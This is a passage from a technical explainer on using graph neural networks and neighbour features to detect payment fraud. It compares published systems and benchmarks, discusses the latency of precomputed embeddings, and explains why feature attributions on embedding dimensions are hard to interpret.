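W₀ corresponds to W_own, and mᵢᵣ is the mean over the neighbours linked to node i by type r. If A shared T's device and B shared only T's billing region, the network would multiply A's features by the device matrix and B's by the region matrix, so training could make a shared device count for more than a shared region.

However, the number of matrices grows quickly. The later eBay system has seven kinds of entity, so a separate matrix for each direction of each link would make fourteen. At that system's embedding length of 512, they would hold about 3.7 million entries per layer, and rare link types would have too little data to train theirs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues reduce the number of trained entries by building every matrix from a few shared ones, mixed in different proportions for each link type. With four shared matrices, the layer would need about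 1.05 million entries.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues' network beat the alternatives at classifying entities in two of four knowledge bases, but not in the other two, where the entities connect only through nodes with very many links. They suspect that plain averaging over neighbors is part of the cause and suggest attention as a remedy. A payment graph has the same problem at a warehouse address or a large merchant.

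In xFraud, Rao and colleagues used a method that takes less computation. They add a learned list of numbers for each type of node and link to the features, and rely on attention to handle the remaining differences between types. They found that sharing weights across node types worked better than using separate weights. Others have applied HinSAGE, a version of GraphSAGE for graphs with several types of node, to credit card fraud. According to *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025), the field still lacks a theoretical framework for such networks. Builders therefore have to find out by experiment how much to separate the types.

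### Training the classifier with the network

The classifier in the example takes only the embedding as input. Tian and colleagues use this design, with a final matrix that turns the embedding into a probability for each class. Rao and colleagues join the payment's original features to its embedding and pass the combined list through a small neural network with two hidden layers. The amount and item category can then affect the score directly, and the embedding can mainly encode what the links add.

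In both cases, the network and the classifier train together. Training uses the error in the final score to adjust both the classifier and the matrices in every layer, so the embeddings become useful for detecting fraud in particular. Hamilton and colleagues compared this with training the embeddings without labels. Joint training raised the F1 score from 0.897 to 0.950 on Reddit posts and from 0.778 to 0.820 on academic papers.

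Even with joint training, the network's inputs may be unfamiliar to an analyst. Lu and colleagues first run each payment through 512 boosted trees. Their GNN then takes as features the values of the leaves that the payment reaches, one per tree, instead of the amount or the device data. Anyone who traced a score back through the layers would arrive at the output of, say, tree 208, and would still have to explain that tree.

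### The two-stage pipeline

Many teams already have a boosted-tree model that works well, and they want to add the graph to it instead of replacing it. In a two-stage pipeline, they compute the embeddings first and give them to the trees as extra columns. T's row would then look like this:

| Amount | New address | Embedding 1 | Embedding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

The existing columns, monitoring and approval process can mostly stay the same, and other models in the company can use the same embeddings. The design remains common. For example, a fraud detection template in NVIDIA's *Supercharging Fraud Detection in Financial Services with Graph Neural Networks (Updated)* (2024) feeds GraphSAGE embeddings to XGBoost. The design's main drawback is that the trees' errors cannot be used to improve the embeddings, because gradient descent needs an output that changes smoothly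 with its inputs and a tree's output jumps at each split.

The first stage can also do without fraud labels, which are rare and arrive late. Hamilton and colleagues offer a version of GraphSAGE that trains its embeddings to be similar for nearby nodes and different for distant ones. An older family of methods does this without using any features. Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, start from random walks, which repeatedly step from a node to one of its neighbours. They treat each walk like a sentence and each node like a word, and borrow a technique that learns word embeddings by predicting nearby words. Each node u gets its own list of numbers f(u). Training adjusts the lists so that nodes which occur near u on the walks have a high probability under

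Pr(n | u) = exp( f(n) · f(u) ) / Σᵥ exp( f(v) · f(u) )

The dot product f(n) · f(u) is large when the two lists point in a similar direction. Computing the sum over every node in the graph would take too long, so training compares each true neighbour with a few random nodes.

Two settings, p and q, control the walks. After a walk goes from node t to node v, a step back to t has weight 1/p, a step to a node that is also linked to t has weight 1, and a step further away has weight 1/q. A large p and a small q push the walk outwards, so that members of the same community get similar embeddings. A large q keeps the walk local, which tends to group nodes that play similar roles, such as hubs. In a graph that links only cards to merchants, two cards or two merchants never have a direct link, so only the weights 1/p and 1/q apply. If p and q are both 1, a walk that has gone from a card to a merchant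 linked to five cards has a 20% chance of returning to the same card. If p is 4 and q is 0.5, the chance is about 3%.

Node2vec has no embedding for a node that was not in the training graph, so a bank can use it for long-lived entities such as merchants, but not for the payment it is scoring. Hamilton and colleagues found that DeepWalk, a simpler relative of node2vec, took 100 to 500 times longer than GraphSAGE to process new nodes because it had to run extra training for each batch of them.

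Retraining can also change every number in the embeddings without making them better or worse. Training depends only on the embeddings' dot products, which stay the same when all the embeddings are rotated together. Boosted trees that split on last month's dimension 17 would make meaningless splits on this month's, so the bank has to retrain them whenever it retrains the embeddings. An attribution to dimension 17 in an old case file would also refer to something different from the current dimension 17.

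### DeepTrax, an early two-stage system

Capital One, an American bank, applied this approach to its card payments. *DeepTrax* (Bruss, Khazane and colleagues, 2019) begins with a graph in which each purchase links an account to a merchant. It reduces this to a graph of merchants alone, where two are linked if the same account bought from both within a short time window. A program lists the linked pairs directly from the table of purchases, without explicitly building the merchant graph, and pairs that occur more often have more influence in training. Training resembles node2vec with single-step walks. Longer time windows made the embeddings worse because they linked unrelated merchants.

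Bruss and colleagues trained embeddings for online and physical merchants separately, because a physical shop mostly shares customers with others in the area, while a large online retailer appears alongside purchases of every kind. Online merchants matter most for card-not-present fraud, but their embeddings lack the geographic patterns that give physical merchants' embeddings much of their structure.

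The embeddings nevertheless captured much that nobody had entered. The nearest neighbours of KFC were Taco Bell, Little Caesars and Burger King. Bruss and colleagues also paired expensive and cheap merchants of the same kind, such as Ritz-Carlton and Fairfield Inn. The lines joining each pair were nearly parallel in a plane that the researchers chose from the main patterns of variation. The embedding represented price level as a direction across several dimensions, so an attribution to any one dimension would not reveal that price was the reason.

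They then tested the embeddings in the bank's fraud model. Adding the embeddings of about a million merchants as extra columns raised average precision by roughly 1.0%. Having so many new columns was a drawback, so they also trained a small neural network to predict fraud from the merchant's embedding alone and gave its output to the fraud model as a single column. This raised average precision by 5.2%. One likely reason is that the small network learned from fraud labels, so its output kept only the part of the embedding that relates to fraud, while the original columns described shopping habits in general.

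Both gains are relative to a baseline that Capital One did not publish, so a 5.2% gain could mean a rise from 0.40 to 0.42 or from 0.80 to 0.84. The single score is the same for every payment at a merchant, so it can help identify shops that attract fraud but cannot separate a thief from an honest customer at the same shop. A team that copies the design should train the small network on different payments from those that train the main model. Otherwise the main model will learn to rely too heavily on a score that looks more accurate on the training data than it will be on new payments.

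### Precomputed embeddings and scoring time

All this must happen in the few hundredths of a second available for each payment. Lu and colleagues timed a conventional GNN, LightGBM (which uses no graph) and their own system, BRIGHT, on 10,000 eBay payments. The table gives milliseconds per payment, from collecting the data to producing the score.

| Model | Average | 99% of payments within |
|---|---|---|
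| LightGBM | 52 | 71 |
| Full GNN, graphics processor | 182 | 251 |
| Full GNN, ordinary processor | 317 | 533 |
| BRIGHT, graphics processor | 54 | 73 |
| BRIGHT, ordinary processor | 72 | 124 |

On a graphics processor, the full GNN spent 114 of its 182 milliseconds searching a database for the payment's neighbours. The database held only 0.7 million nodes, about 1% of the training graph, so searching a full-size database could take longer.

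BRIGHT avoids the search by splitting the network in two. The larger part, which Lu and colleagues tried with between four and sixteen layers, runs once a day. It computes an embedding for every card, device, address and other entity, and saves them in a store where they can be looked up by identifier almost instantly. At the checkout, the system looks up the embeddings of the entities named in the payment request and runs one last layer that combines them with the payment's own features. That layer takes about 2 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Nearly all of the remaining 52 milliseconds are spent running the boosted trees that prepare the features. The two parts still train together, so BRIGHT keeps the fast scoring of a two-stage pipeline without its main drawback.

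In the example, the neighbour part, (3.5, 0.5), depends only on A and B, so a bank can compute it overnight and store it under the device. When T arrives, the bank only has to compute T's own part, (0.2, 0.2), and add it.

An out-of-date stored value can make the score wrong. If A and B took place this morning, last night's value for the device does not include them, and T gets a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.73. The same happens with a new device, which has no stored value.

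Updating every embedding after every payment takes a lot of computation, because a new link affects more embeddings with each layer in the network. With one layer, it changes the embeddings of the two nodes it joins. With two layers, it also changes those of their neighbours, and with three, those of the neighbours' neighbours. If every node has ten other neighbours, the link changes 2, 22 and 222 embeddings respectively. Payment graphs are sparser than that on average, but one order to a busy warehouse can change thousands of embeddings. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that covers 194 million nodes and periodically recomputes the embeddings of a large set of active users instead of following each change as it happens. According to *Incremental GNN Embedding Computation on Streaming Graphs* (2026), many industrial systems do the same, and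 the delay can lead to wrong results for hundreds of thousands of users. That paper and *Ripple* (2025) develop ways to update only the embeddings that a change affects.

Some companies give the graph model more time instead. At WeChat Pay, according to *Grad* (2025), blacklists and fixed rules block obvious cases immediately, and the GNN examines everyone else afterwards. An online shop could do the same with the camera order, since it can cancel until the parcel leaves the warehouse. A seller of gift cards or downloads doesn't have that time. The credit risk system in *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (2026) processes a million users in 2.78 seconds, then combines the result with other features in a final model. It handles users in bulk, so that figure doesn't show how quickly it could answer a request about one payment.

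*Ripple* also points out that most applications need the same transaction to get the same result on every request if nothing else has changed. Randomly sampling neighbours can give different results because two requests may draw different samples. Stored embeddings give the same result until the next update, after which the same payment may get a different score. A bank that wants to explain a declined payment a week later therefore has to save the embeddings it used along with the score.

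## What links between accounts and merchants add to detection

A bank that adds a graph to its fraud model gets a larger system, stored embeddings that go out of date, and scores that are harder to explain. Whether better detection justifies this depends on the kind of fraud. Links help when criminals reuse something, such as a phone, an address or a merchant's checkout page, but they can hurt detection when a fraudulent payment connects mostly to honest ones. A few readable counts of these links, added to the table as ordinary columns, often improve detection as much as a graph neural network does.

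### Frauds that a single row cannot show

A thief can replace a stolen card number more easily than a delivery address. Rao and colleagues observe that an honest user and a thief may use the same card at different times, while a warehouse address linked to fraud tends to stay linked to it. The forty orders from one phone and the two orders to one address are frauds of this kind, in which each order is plausible on its own and only the shared identifier is suspicious.

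The clearest sign of card testing is the merchant's payment total. A criminal with 500 stolen card numbers uses a program to try each one on a small purchase, such as a £1 donation on a charity's website, to find out which still work. Each row in the data is a small payment from a card with no recent fraud. But the charity normally takes 20 payments an hour, and during the attack it takes 520, about 96% of them fraudulent. A network that averages neighbours needs the merchant's total as a separate feature.

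Other kinds of models can catch this too. Stripe reports that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, improved its detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%, according to the technology news site The Stack.

A careful fraud ring limits how many cards share any one identifier. Suppose eight stolen cards make one order each. The first order shares a phone with the second, the second shares an address with the third, the third shares an email address with the fourth, and so on. Each shared identifier is then linked to exactly two cards, as a couple's tablet might be. Finding the whole group requires following all seven connections. In a graph with entity nodes, a GNN needs fourteen layers to pass information from one end of this chain to the other.

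Networks that deep are prone to over-smoothing. In *Graph Neural Network with One-side Edge Sampling for Fraud Detection*, Trieu (2026) cites experiments showing that performance fell beyond three layers. Trieu proposes training on a graph sampled from the links that the network already classifies correctly and confidently. A much simpler algorithm can find the ring by following the links and adding a column for the size of each payment's connected group, which is eight here.

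### Why neighbours help when fraud clusters

In the earlier example, 680 of a million remote payments are fraudulent. If 10% of the frauds and 0.01% of the legitimate payments come from a device with an earlier confirmed fraud, those devices produce 68 frauds and about 100 legitimate payments. A payment from such a device then has about a 40% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 0.068% for payments in general, although these devices account for only a tenth of the fraud.

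Neighbours' features can help even before any chargeback arrives, because they act as extra measurements of the same thing. Suppose a risk signal averages 0 for legitimate payments and 1 for fraudulent ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A model that flags every payment above 0.5 misses 31% of frauds. If a fraudulent payment has eight fraudulent neighbours and the model averages all nine signals, the standard deviation of that average is only a third, provided the noise in each signal is independent, and the model misses about 7% of such frauds.

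This works only if linked payments tend to have the same label, a property known as homophily. Only some identifiers have it, so Rao and colleagues tested for it when they chose eBay's entities.

### When neighbours mislead

When a thief steals one card and makes one purchase, the card's earlier payments were made by its owner, and the merchant's other customers are mostly honest. Linked nodes then have different labels, a pattern researchers call heterophily.

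If the fraudulent payment in the example has eight honest neighbours, the average of the nine signals is centred on 1/9 instead of 1. The model then misses the fraud 88% of the time, because the average falls below the 0.5 threshold. A model without links would miss it only 31% of the time.

The damage comes from blending a payment's features with those of its neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN), an early and widely used design, averages the two together. GraphSAGE uses separate matrices for them, which preserves the payment's own signal and lets the network learn to compare it with the neighbours' signals. This comparison helps because a £900 order is ordinary for someone who often buys cameras but odd on a card that has only paid for groceries, so a card's honest history can be evidence that a new payment is fraudulent.

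*GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 models on ten real datasets in which a minority of nodes are anomalous, such as fraudulent users, fake reviews or overdue loans. After tuning, a plain neural network that doesn't use links had an average precision of 0.445, averaged over nine of the datasets. Of two models that do use links, the GCN scored lower, at 0.364, and GraphSAGE scored higher, at 0.493.

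One way to avoid misleading neighbours is to link a payment only to the same cardholder's other payments. Amiri and Jaf, in *Multi-Edge Intra-Group Graph Construction for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, argue that links across cardholders can dilute the signs that one account has been compromised. They connect each payment to the cardholder's three previous payments, to up to five similar ones, and to the neighbouring payments at the same merchant, and score it with an attention network. On the simulated Sparkov data, using all three kinds of link gave an F1 score of 0.909. Links to recent payments alone did slightly better (0.920), and links to similar payments alone did much worse (0.522).

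On IBM's simulated TabFormer data, the F1 score was 0.763, and the choice of links made almost no difference. Amiri and Jaf attribute this to sparse histories, since the average payment had only 1.1 links, mostly to itself. Their sampling contributed to the sparsity by removing most of the cardholders' histories before they drew any links. They kept all 29,757 frauds but only ten legitimate payments for each, a total of 327,327 out of 24.4 million payments.

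The sampling also inflates the scores. Fraud makes up 18% of their Sparkov test set, and their model catches 87.7% of it while wrongly flagging 1.19% of legitimate payments. At the European fraud rate of 0.068%, the same rates would give a precision of about 5% and an F1 score of about 0.09. The design also cannot detect card testing or a fraud ring, because every link stays within one cardholder's history.

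### Early results at eBay and NVIDIA

Rao and colleagues tested xFraud on a graph of 1.1 billion nodes and 3.7 billion links, one of the largest in the field at the time. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. With the graph divided among eight machines, the results were:

| Model | AUC, 8 machines | AUC, 16 machines |
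|---|---|---|
| xFraud | 0.907 | 0.889 |
| GEM, a design from Alibaba for finding malicious accounts | 0.896 | 0.894 |
| Graph attention network | 0.888 | 0.887 |

All three models use the links, so the comparison shows which network used them best on eight machines, not how much the links add to tabular data. The ranking is also fragile. Each machine trains on its own part of the graph, and dividing the graph into smaller parts cuts more links. On sixteen machines xFraud lost 0.018, more than its earlier lead of 0.011, and fell behind GEM. The figures are averages of only two training runs.

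A high AUC can hide poor performance at the top of the ranking, where a bank makes its decisions. Tang and colleagues give the example of ten anomalies among 1,000 items, ranked 11th to 20th. The AUC is 0.99, but the average precision is 0.33. In the eBay test, filters had removed some payments from the data and sampling had removed many legitimate ones, which left a fraud share of 4.33%. Rao and colleagues estimate that without the sampling, one in three flagged payments would be fraudulent at a recall of 10%. Investigators could work with that precision, but the model would miss 90% of the fraud.

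NVIDIA's *Optimizing Fraud Detection in Financial Services with Graph Neural Networks* compares a model with and without the graph. The graph is built from the TabFormer data, with a node for each card and each merchant and a link for each payment. A network of the kind Schlichtkrull and colleagues introduced learns to tell real card-merchant pairs from random ones, without fraud labels. XGBoost then gets the payment's own columns plus the embeddings of its card and merchant. The training payments are from before 2018 and the test payments are from after that year. Adding the embeddings raised average precision from 0.79 to 0.9.

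The split by year is sound, but the comparison favours the embeddings in two ways. NVIDIA removed test payments whose card or merchant did not appear in the training data, so every test payment had an embedding. The baseline's columns also describe only the payment, such as its amount, location and the merchant's line of business, not the history of the card or merchant. Adding the number of recent payments on the card, or the merchant's past fraud rate, might have closed some of the gap. NVIDIA mentions such neighbour statistics as an established alternative but doesn't test them. The relative gain is 14%, compared with 1.0% to 5.2% when Capital One added DeepTrax to a working bank model.

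### Named neighbour features

A named neighbour feature is a graph statistic that people can read, such as the number of distinct cards used on a device in the past day, the number of payments at a merchant in the past hour, or the share of earlier orders to an address that ended in a chargeback. A program computes these features from the links and adds them to the table of payments as columns. They are the main alternative to embeddings because boosted trees can use them without a neural network and analysts can check them.

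Tang and colleagues built a simple version that computes the average of each column over a node's neighbours, then the average of those averages, and so on. The trees receive all of these next to the node's own columns:

score(v) = Trees( [ h⁰ᵥ ‖ h¹ᵥ ‖ … ‖ hᴸᵥ ] )

Here h⁰ᵥ is the node's own row, h¹ᵥ the average over its neighbours, and ‖ joins the lists end to end. None of the averages requires training. For payment T from the previous section, whose device had made two large orders to new addresses, one round of averaging gives this row:

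| Amount | New address | Neighbours' average amount | Neighbours' share of new addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

Every column here still has a meaning, whereas the network had turned the same information into the embedding (3.7, 0.7). The payment's own values also stay separate from the averages, so the values of honest neighbours don't change them.

XGBoost with neighbour averages had the highest average precision over the nine datasets, 0.590, compared with 0.550 for XGBoost without links and 0.496 for the best GNN. Tree models with neighbour averages led on six of the ten datasets. Three of the ten concern finance. The table also includes a social network, where the result was very different.

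| Dataset | What the links are | XGBoost without averages | Best GNN | XGBoost with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Finance (fraudulent users) | transactions | 0.826 | 0.894 | 0.901 |
| Elliptic (illicit Bitcoin transactions) | payment flows | 0.769 | 0.620 | 0.778 |
| DGraph-Fin (overdue loans) | loan guarantors | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| T-Social (anomalous accounts) | friendships | 0.166 | 0.991 | 0.973 |

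On T-Finance and T-Social, the links clearly matter, and simple averages over neighbours perform almost as well as the best GNN. On Elliptic, the averages add little, probably because the dataset already includes columns that summarise neighbouring transactions. No method works well on DGraph-Fin, where nodes have 1.16 links on average and almost all the anomalous nodes have the same features as normal ones.

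Tang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the trees' lead. Anomalies tend to form several scattered clusters, and trees can draw a separate boundary around each, whereas the final layers of a GNN tend to draw one smooth boundary. Most of these datasets also mix different kinds of columns, such as age and gender, which suits trees. GNNs were competitive on the three datasets whose columns come from text. Payment tables look much more like the datasets with mixed columns.

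GNNs also depended more on access to the test data during training. When Tang and colleagues hid Elliptic's test transactions and their links, the average precision of GHRN, the best GNN under that condition, fell from 0.866 to 0.254, while that of XGBoost with averages fell from 0.896 to 0.762. On DGraph-Fin, GHRN scored higher than the trees when the test data was hidden, at 0.040 compared with 0.028.

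The one clear win for a GNN was on Yelp reviews with only 100 labelled nodes for training, where CARE-GNN had an average precision of 0.687 and XGBoost with averages had 0.248. CARE-GNN handles the three types of link in that data separately and filters out neighbours that look like camouflage, while XGBoost received one average over all types. With all the labels, XGBoost led 0.870 to 0.811. This suggests that a bank with few labels has more to gain from a specialised network, or at least from separate averages for devices, addresses and merchants.

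None of these datasets contains card payments, and most of the tests used random splits.

### Counting patterns in transfers

*Graph Feature Preprocessor* (Blanuša, Cravero Baraja and colleagues, 2024) describes IBM software that keeps recent transfers between accounts in memory as a graph and adds columns to each new transfer. Some columns count how many accounts have paid into an account (fan-in) and how many it has paid (fan-out). Others count larger patterns, such as money that returns to its starting account (a cycle), or money that leaves one account, passes through several others and comes together again (scatter-gather). The rest give statistics for each account, such as the average amount received.

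The test used simulated money-laundering data, in which about one transfer in a thousand is illicit. The table shows XGBoost's F1 score as each group of columns was added, with updates in batches of 128 transfers.

| Columns | Small dataset | Medium dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer's own fields | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| + fan-in and fan-out | 0.569 | 0.530 |
| + cycles and scatter-gather | 0.586 | 0.554 |
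| + account statistics | 0.632 | 0.657 |
| Best of three GNNs | 0.568 | 0.597 |

Simple neighbour counts provide most of the gain. They match the best GNN on the small dataset, and the trees need the account statistics to beat it on the medium one. The more complex patterns that the software specialises in add about two points. They would matter even less for card payments, because money cannot travel in a circle when cards only pay merchants. Fan-in, the number of cards that paid a merchant in the past hour, carries over directly because card testing changes it.

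The software takes 30 milliseconds on average to process a batch of 128 transfers, so a bank could run it at the checkout. Its weakness, as Blanuša and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to define the patterns in advance. The simulated data may also favour it, if the simulated launderers follow the patterns it counts. In a test on finding payments to phishing accounts in real data from the Ethereum cryptocurrency, LightGBM with the added columns scored 0.510, about the same as the best GNN, which scored 0.515.

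That tie required all the test transactions to be in the graph at once, including those that came later than the one being scored. When the software processed them in batches of 128, LightGBM's score fell to 0.402. This drop of 0.108 is a rare measurement of how much access to later transactions can raise a score. The GNN also had the whole test set in memory, and there is no score for it with the more realistic batches.

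*Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (Nguyen, Boersma and Acar, 2025) compared a GNN with XGBoost on an extended version of the Elliptic data. XGBoost clearly outperformed the GNN, with F1 scores of 0.920 for transactions and 0.887 for wallets, compared with 0.807 and 0.806. The GNN's reported F1 scores must be wrong, because they are higher than both its precision and its recall. Recomputing them from precision and recall gives 0.772 and 0.788, so the gap is probably a little wider.

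The result is less clear as evidence about links, because Nguyen and colleagues do not specify whether the XGBoost baseline used neighbour features. Of the 165 columns in the transaction data, 72 summarise neighbouring transactions. They removed these from the GNN's inputs because message passing does the same job. If XGBoost kept them, it was using the links too, and the comparison is another case of precomputed neighbour features outperforming a GNN. If it did not, trees without any link information outperformed a GNN that had it.

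### A planted fraud ring

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) combines counts and embeddings in one model and tests it on ordinary fraud and on rings, using PaySim's simulated mobile money transfers. XGBoost first reached an average precision of 0.998, but an artifact of the simulator had inflated the score. The change in the sender's balance matched the transfer amount almost exactly in 99.45% of frauds, compared with 21.3% of legitimate transfers. When Sharma, who ran the study, removed the sender's balances, the score dropped to 0.768.

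Sharma then added 69 graph columns. Five were readable and recorded how often the sender and the recipient appear in the data, whether each appears more than once, and how many distinct senders have paid the recipient. The other 64 held node2vec embeddings of the two accounts. With all 69, average precision was 0.761, slightly lower than without them. On the 103,165 test transfers that were hardest for the original model to classify, the graph columns raised average precision from 0.0062 to 0.0086, but only 184 of those transfers were frauds, and both scores are close to useless.

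In PaySim, most senders appear only once and the frauds resemble the takeover of a single account, so a graph can add little information. Sharma therefore planted 40 fraud rings, each with five accounts and six fraudulent transfers. The test set contained 39 of these 240 transfers. The model without graph columns caught 30 of the 39, and the model with them caught all 39. On PaySim's original frauds, recall was slightly lower with the graph columns, at 0.884 compared with 0.892 without them.

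This is weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests, because the test is transductive, meaning the graph that produced the columns already contained the test transfers. The first transfer in a ring therefore came with counts that included the later ones. The random split also assigned transfers individually, so on average five of each ring's six transfers were in the training data with their fraud labels. The model only had to recognise another transfer between accounts in its training data. A bank facing a new ring would have neither counts from later transfers nor labelled transfers from that ring.

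The node2vec embeddings cannot account for the gain, because Sharma trained them before planting the rings, so the new accounts had 64 zeros in place of an embedding. Sharma attributes the improvement mainly to the readable counts, which fits the results with IBM's software.

However, the zeros may have helped for a reason unrelated to fraud. In the original data, only accounts that appear once have zeros instead of real embeddings. An account with a high count and a row of zeros therefore occurs only in a planted ring, and trees can easily learn that combination. Repeating the test without the node2vec columns would show how much the counts achieve on their own.

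### Live payments in 2026

The strongest recent results come from large models that combine several sources of information. JPMorganChase has trained one model on card, bank-transfer and wire payments, using up to 400 billion tokens. It improved card fraud detection by up to 85.5% over the bank's specialised models, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026). That figure compares one general model with several specialised ones, so it doesn't show whether the model uses links between accounts or how much they would improve detection.

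*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the payments company Ant International. The model has about 7 billion parameters and three parts. The first processes the past payments of the user, card and device, the second processes a table of features, and the third is a graph attention network over connections between users. The company computes the graph embeddings in advance and looks them up at checkout.

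Ant International tested the model on live traffic from June to October 2026, assigning 30% of its platform's transactions at random to the new model, to XGBoost or to an older neural network. For the first eight weeks, all three scored payments but did not affect decisions. The 0.5% of payments that each model scored highest contained 29.8% of the fraud for the new model, 16.5% for the older network and 7.4% for XGBoost. Over the next ten weeks, each model made real decisions under the same rules and 0.5% limit. The chargeback rate by value was 28% lower with the new model than with XGBoost, or 26% lower after adjusting for differences in dates. Over the whole trial, the loss rate was 37.88% lower.

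Random assignment and real money make this much better evidence than a score on a public dataset. It shows that the whole system works, but the comparison with XGBoost doesn't isolate the graph's effect, because the new model also has payment histories, pretraining on unlabelled data and far more parameters. The histories already contain some links. In a graph with device nodes, a device's past payments are two steps from the current one, so the model can detect forty cards on one phone without the graph part. The connections between users can add information about people who share no device or card with the current payment.

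Han and colleagues also ran the model on the TabFormer data, and it had an average precision of 0.383, the best of six models built for transaction data. NVIDIA's XGBoost scored 0.79 on the same dataset without a graph. The two tests used different columns and selected their test payments differently, which evidently changed the score more than any graph did.

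## Why feature attributions stop at the embedding

In a two-stage pipeline, SHAP divides the score only among the final classifier's inputs, which are the embedding dimensions and any ordinary columns. The neighbours' amounts and addresses are inputs to the network that produces the embedding, so SHAP gives them no separate credit. The contributions still add up exactly to the score, but those for the embedding dimensions refer to numbers that an analyst cannot check against the payment records. This problem has several causes, and fixing one does not fix the others.

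### Many features in each dimension

Payment T in the worked example is an order of ordinary size to a known address. Two earlier payments from the same device, A and B, were large orders to new addresses. T's embedding is (3.7, 0.7), and its log-odds are dimension 1 minus dimension 2 minus 2, or 3.7 − 0.7 − 2 = 1.0. With an all-zero reference input, the attribution is +3.7 for dimension 1 and −0.7 for dimension 2.

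Multiplying out the matrices shows what each dimension contains:

dimension 1 = own amount + own address flag + neighbours' average amount + 2 × neighbours' share of new addresses

dimension 2 = own amount − own address flag + neighbours' average amount − neighbours' share of new addresses

Dimension 1 rises with the amounts, so an analyst who knew this might conclude that large amounts raised the score. They had no effect on it. Both amounts enter both dimensions with the same weight, and the classifier subtracts one dimension from the other, so the amounts cancel:

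log-odds = 2 × own address flag + 3 × neighbours' share of new addresses − 2

T's whole score comes from the new addresses on A and B. (The example leaves out ReLU. With it, the amounts would cancel only while both dimensions stayed positive.)

Two quite different payments can also have the same embedding. Let U be an order 1.7 standard deviations above the average, sent to a known address, from a device whose earlier orders were of average size and went to new addresses. Its embedding is (3.7, 0.7), the same as T's, so it gets the same score and attribution, even though T is an ordinary order that follows large ones. No method that uses only the embedding can tell the two payments apart.

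Real embeddings compress far more. A two-layer GraphSAGE that samples 25 neighbours and then 10 for each of those can draw on 276 payments, including the one it is scoring. If each payment has 431 features, as in the IEEE-CIS data, nearly 119,000 numbers go into an embedding of perhaps 64 numbers.

Training could give each dimension a single clear meaning, but nothing in particular makes it do so. Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *DINE*, tested this on an artificial graph of 80 nodes in eight separate groups. They trained an eight-dimensional embedding with DeepWalk, the simpler relative of node2vec. Each dimension could have stood for one group, but most did not match any single group. They then built a method that converts finished embeddings into new ones whose dimensions match groups more closely and that predict links almost as well. That would help an analyst see which cluster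 of accounts a payment belongs to, but not whether the amount or the address mattered.

### Other customers' payments in the same number

Of the 3.7 in dimension 1, T's own features supply 0.2, payment A supplies 2.0 and payment B supplies 1.5. About 95% of the largest contribution to T's score therefore comes from payments that other people may have made. An analyst who calls T's customer about the order would be asking about the wrong payment. She needs to know that the device had been used before, and by whom, but an attribution to dimension 1 doesn't identify the device.

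Nobody can recover A and B from the stored embedding either, because the network averages the neighbours before it multiplies them by its matrix. A single earlier order with a standardised amount of 1.5 and a new address would give the same average as A and B together. A bank that wants to reconstruct the reasons for a decision has to save the embedding and also the list of neighbours and their features at the time, because later payments will have changed the device's neighbourhood by the time a customer complains.

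### The same score from different dimensions

The dimensions are hard to read because each contains too much, but a deeper problem is that the same model could have had different dimensions. We could replace T's two dimensions with their difference, 3.7 − 0.7 = 3.0, and their sum, 3.7 + 0.7 = 4.4, and do the same for every other payment. If we also changed the final weights from (1, −1) to (1, 0), the classifier would use the difference, ignore the sum and subtract 2 as before, so every payment would keep the same score.

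| | Original dimensions | Re-mixed dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of T | (3.7, 0.7) | (3.0, 4.4) |
| Final weights | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Log-odds of T | 3.7 − 0.7 − 2 = 1.0 | 3.0 + 0 − 2 = 1.0 |
| Attribution | +3.7 and −0.7 | +3.0 and 0 |

Every payment keeps exactly the same score, so no accuracy test could favour one version over the other, but the attributions differ. The second dimension lowers the fraud score in the original version, whereas in the re-mixed version it has the larger value but no effect on the score. Both sets of attributions are correct Shapley values for their own inputs.

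Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves the general case for embeddings that feed a weighted sum. If Q is any rotation, u an embedding and w its weights, then

(Qᵀw) · (Qᵀu) = w · u

so rotating the embeddings and the weights together leaves every prediction unchanged. (The difference and sum are a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a stretch by √2.) With 64 dimensions, a rotation has 2,016 independent angles to choose from. A builder could pick one that puts the classifier's whole weight on a single dimension, or one that spreads it evenly over all 64, without altering a single decision.

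Papageorgiou concludes that interpretation should rest on predictive performance and on relationships in the embedding rather than on coordinate values. Rotations preserve distances, so the payments most similar to T stay the most similar. A bank can therefore show an analyst the nearest past cases, but a claim that dimension 2 lowered the score depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

The argument also covers classifiers with hidden layers, such as the small network in eBay's xFraud. According to *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), rotating a layer's output leaves the network's result unchanged if the weights applied to that output are adjusted to undo the rotation. This holds exactly for a plain feed-forward network but only approximately for transformers, where normalisation can prevent exact cancellation.

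Boosted trees are sensitive to rotations of the embedding because each split tests one column. The rule "difference above 2" takes one split on the rotated columns, but trees using the original pair need many splits to approximate it. A bank that refitted its trees after a rotation would get different splits and attributions and somewhat different scores, although the columns hold the same information. In a two-stage pipeline with trees, the choice of coordinates therefore affects the explanation and, to a lesser extent, the decision.

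### New dimensions after every retraining

Retraining a model has an effect similar to deliberately re-mixing the dimensions of its embeddings. In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) trained five embedding methods repeatedly on the same data with identical settings, varying only the random elements of training, such as the starting values and the sampled neighbours. They made 30 runs for nearly every combination of method, real graph and embedding length, and produced more than 150,000 embeddings in all.

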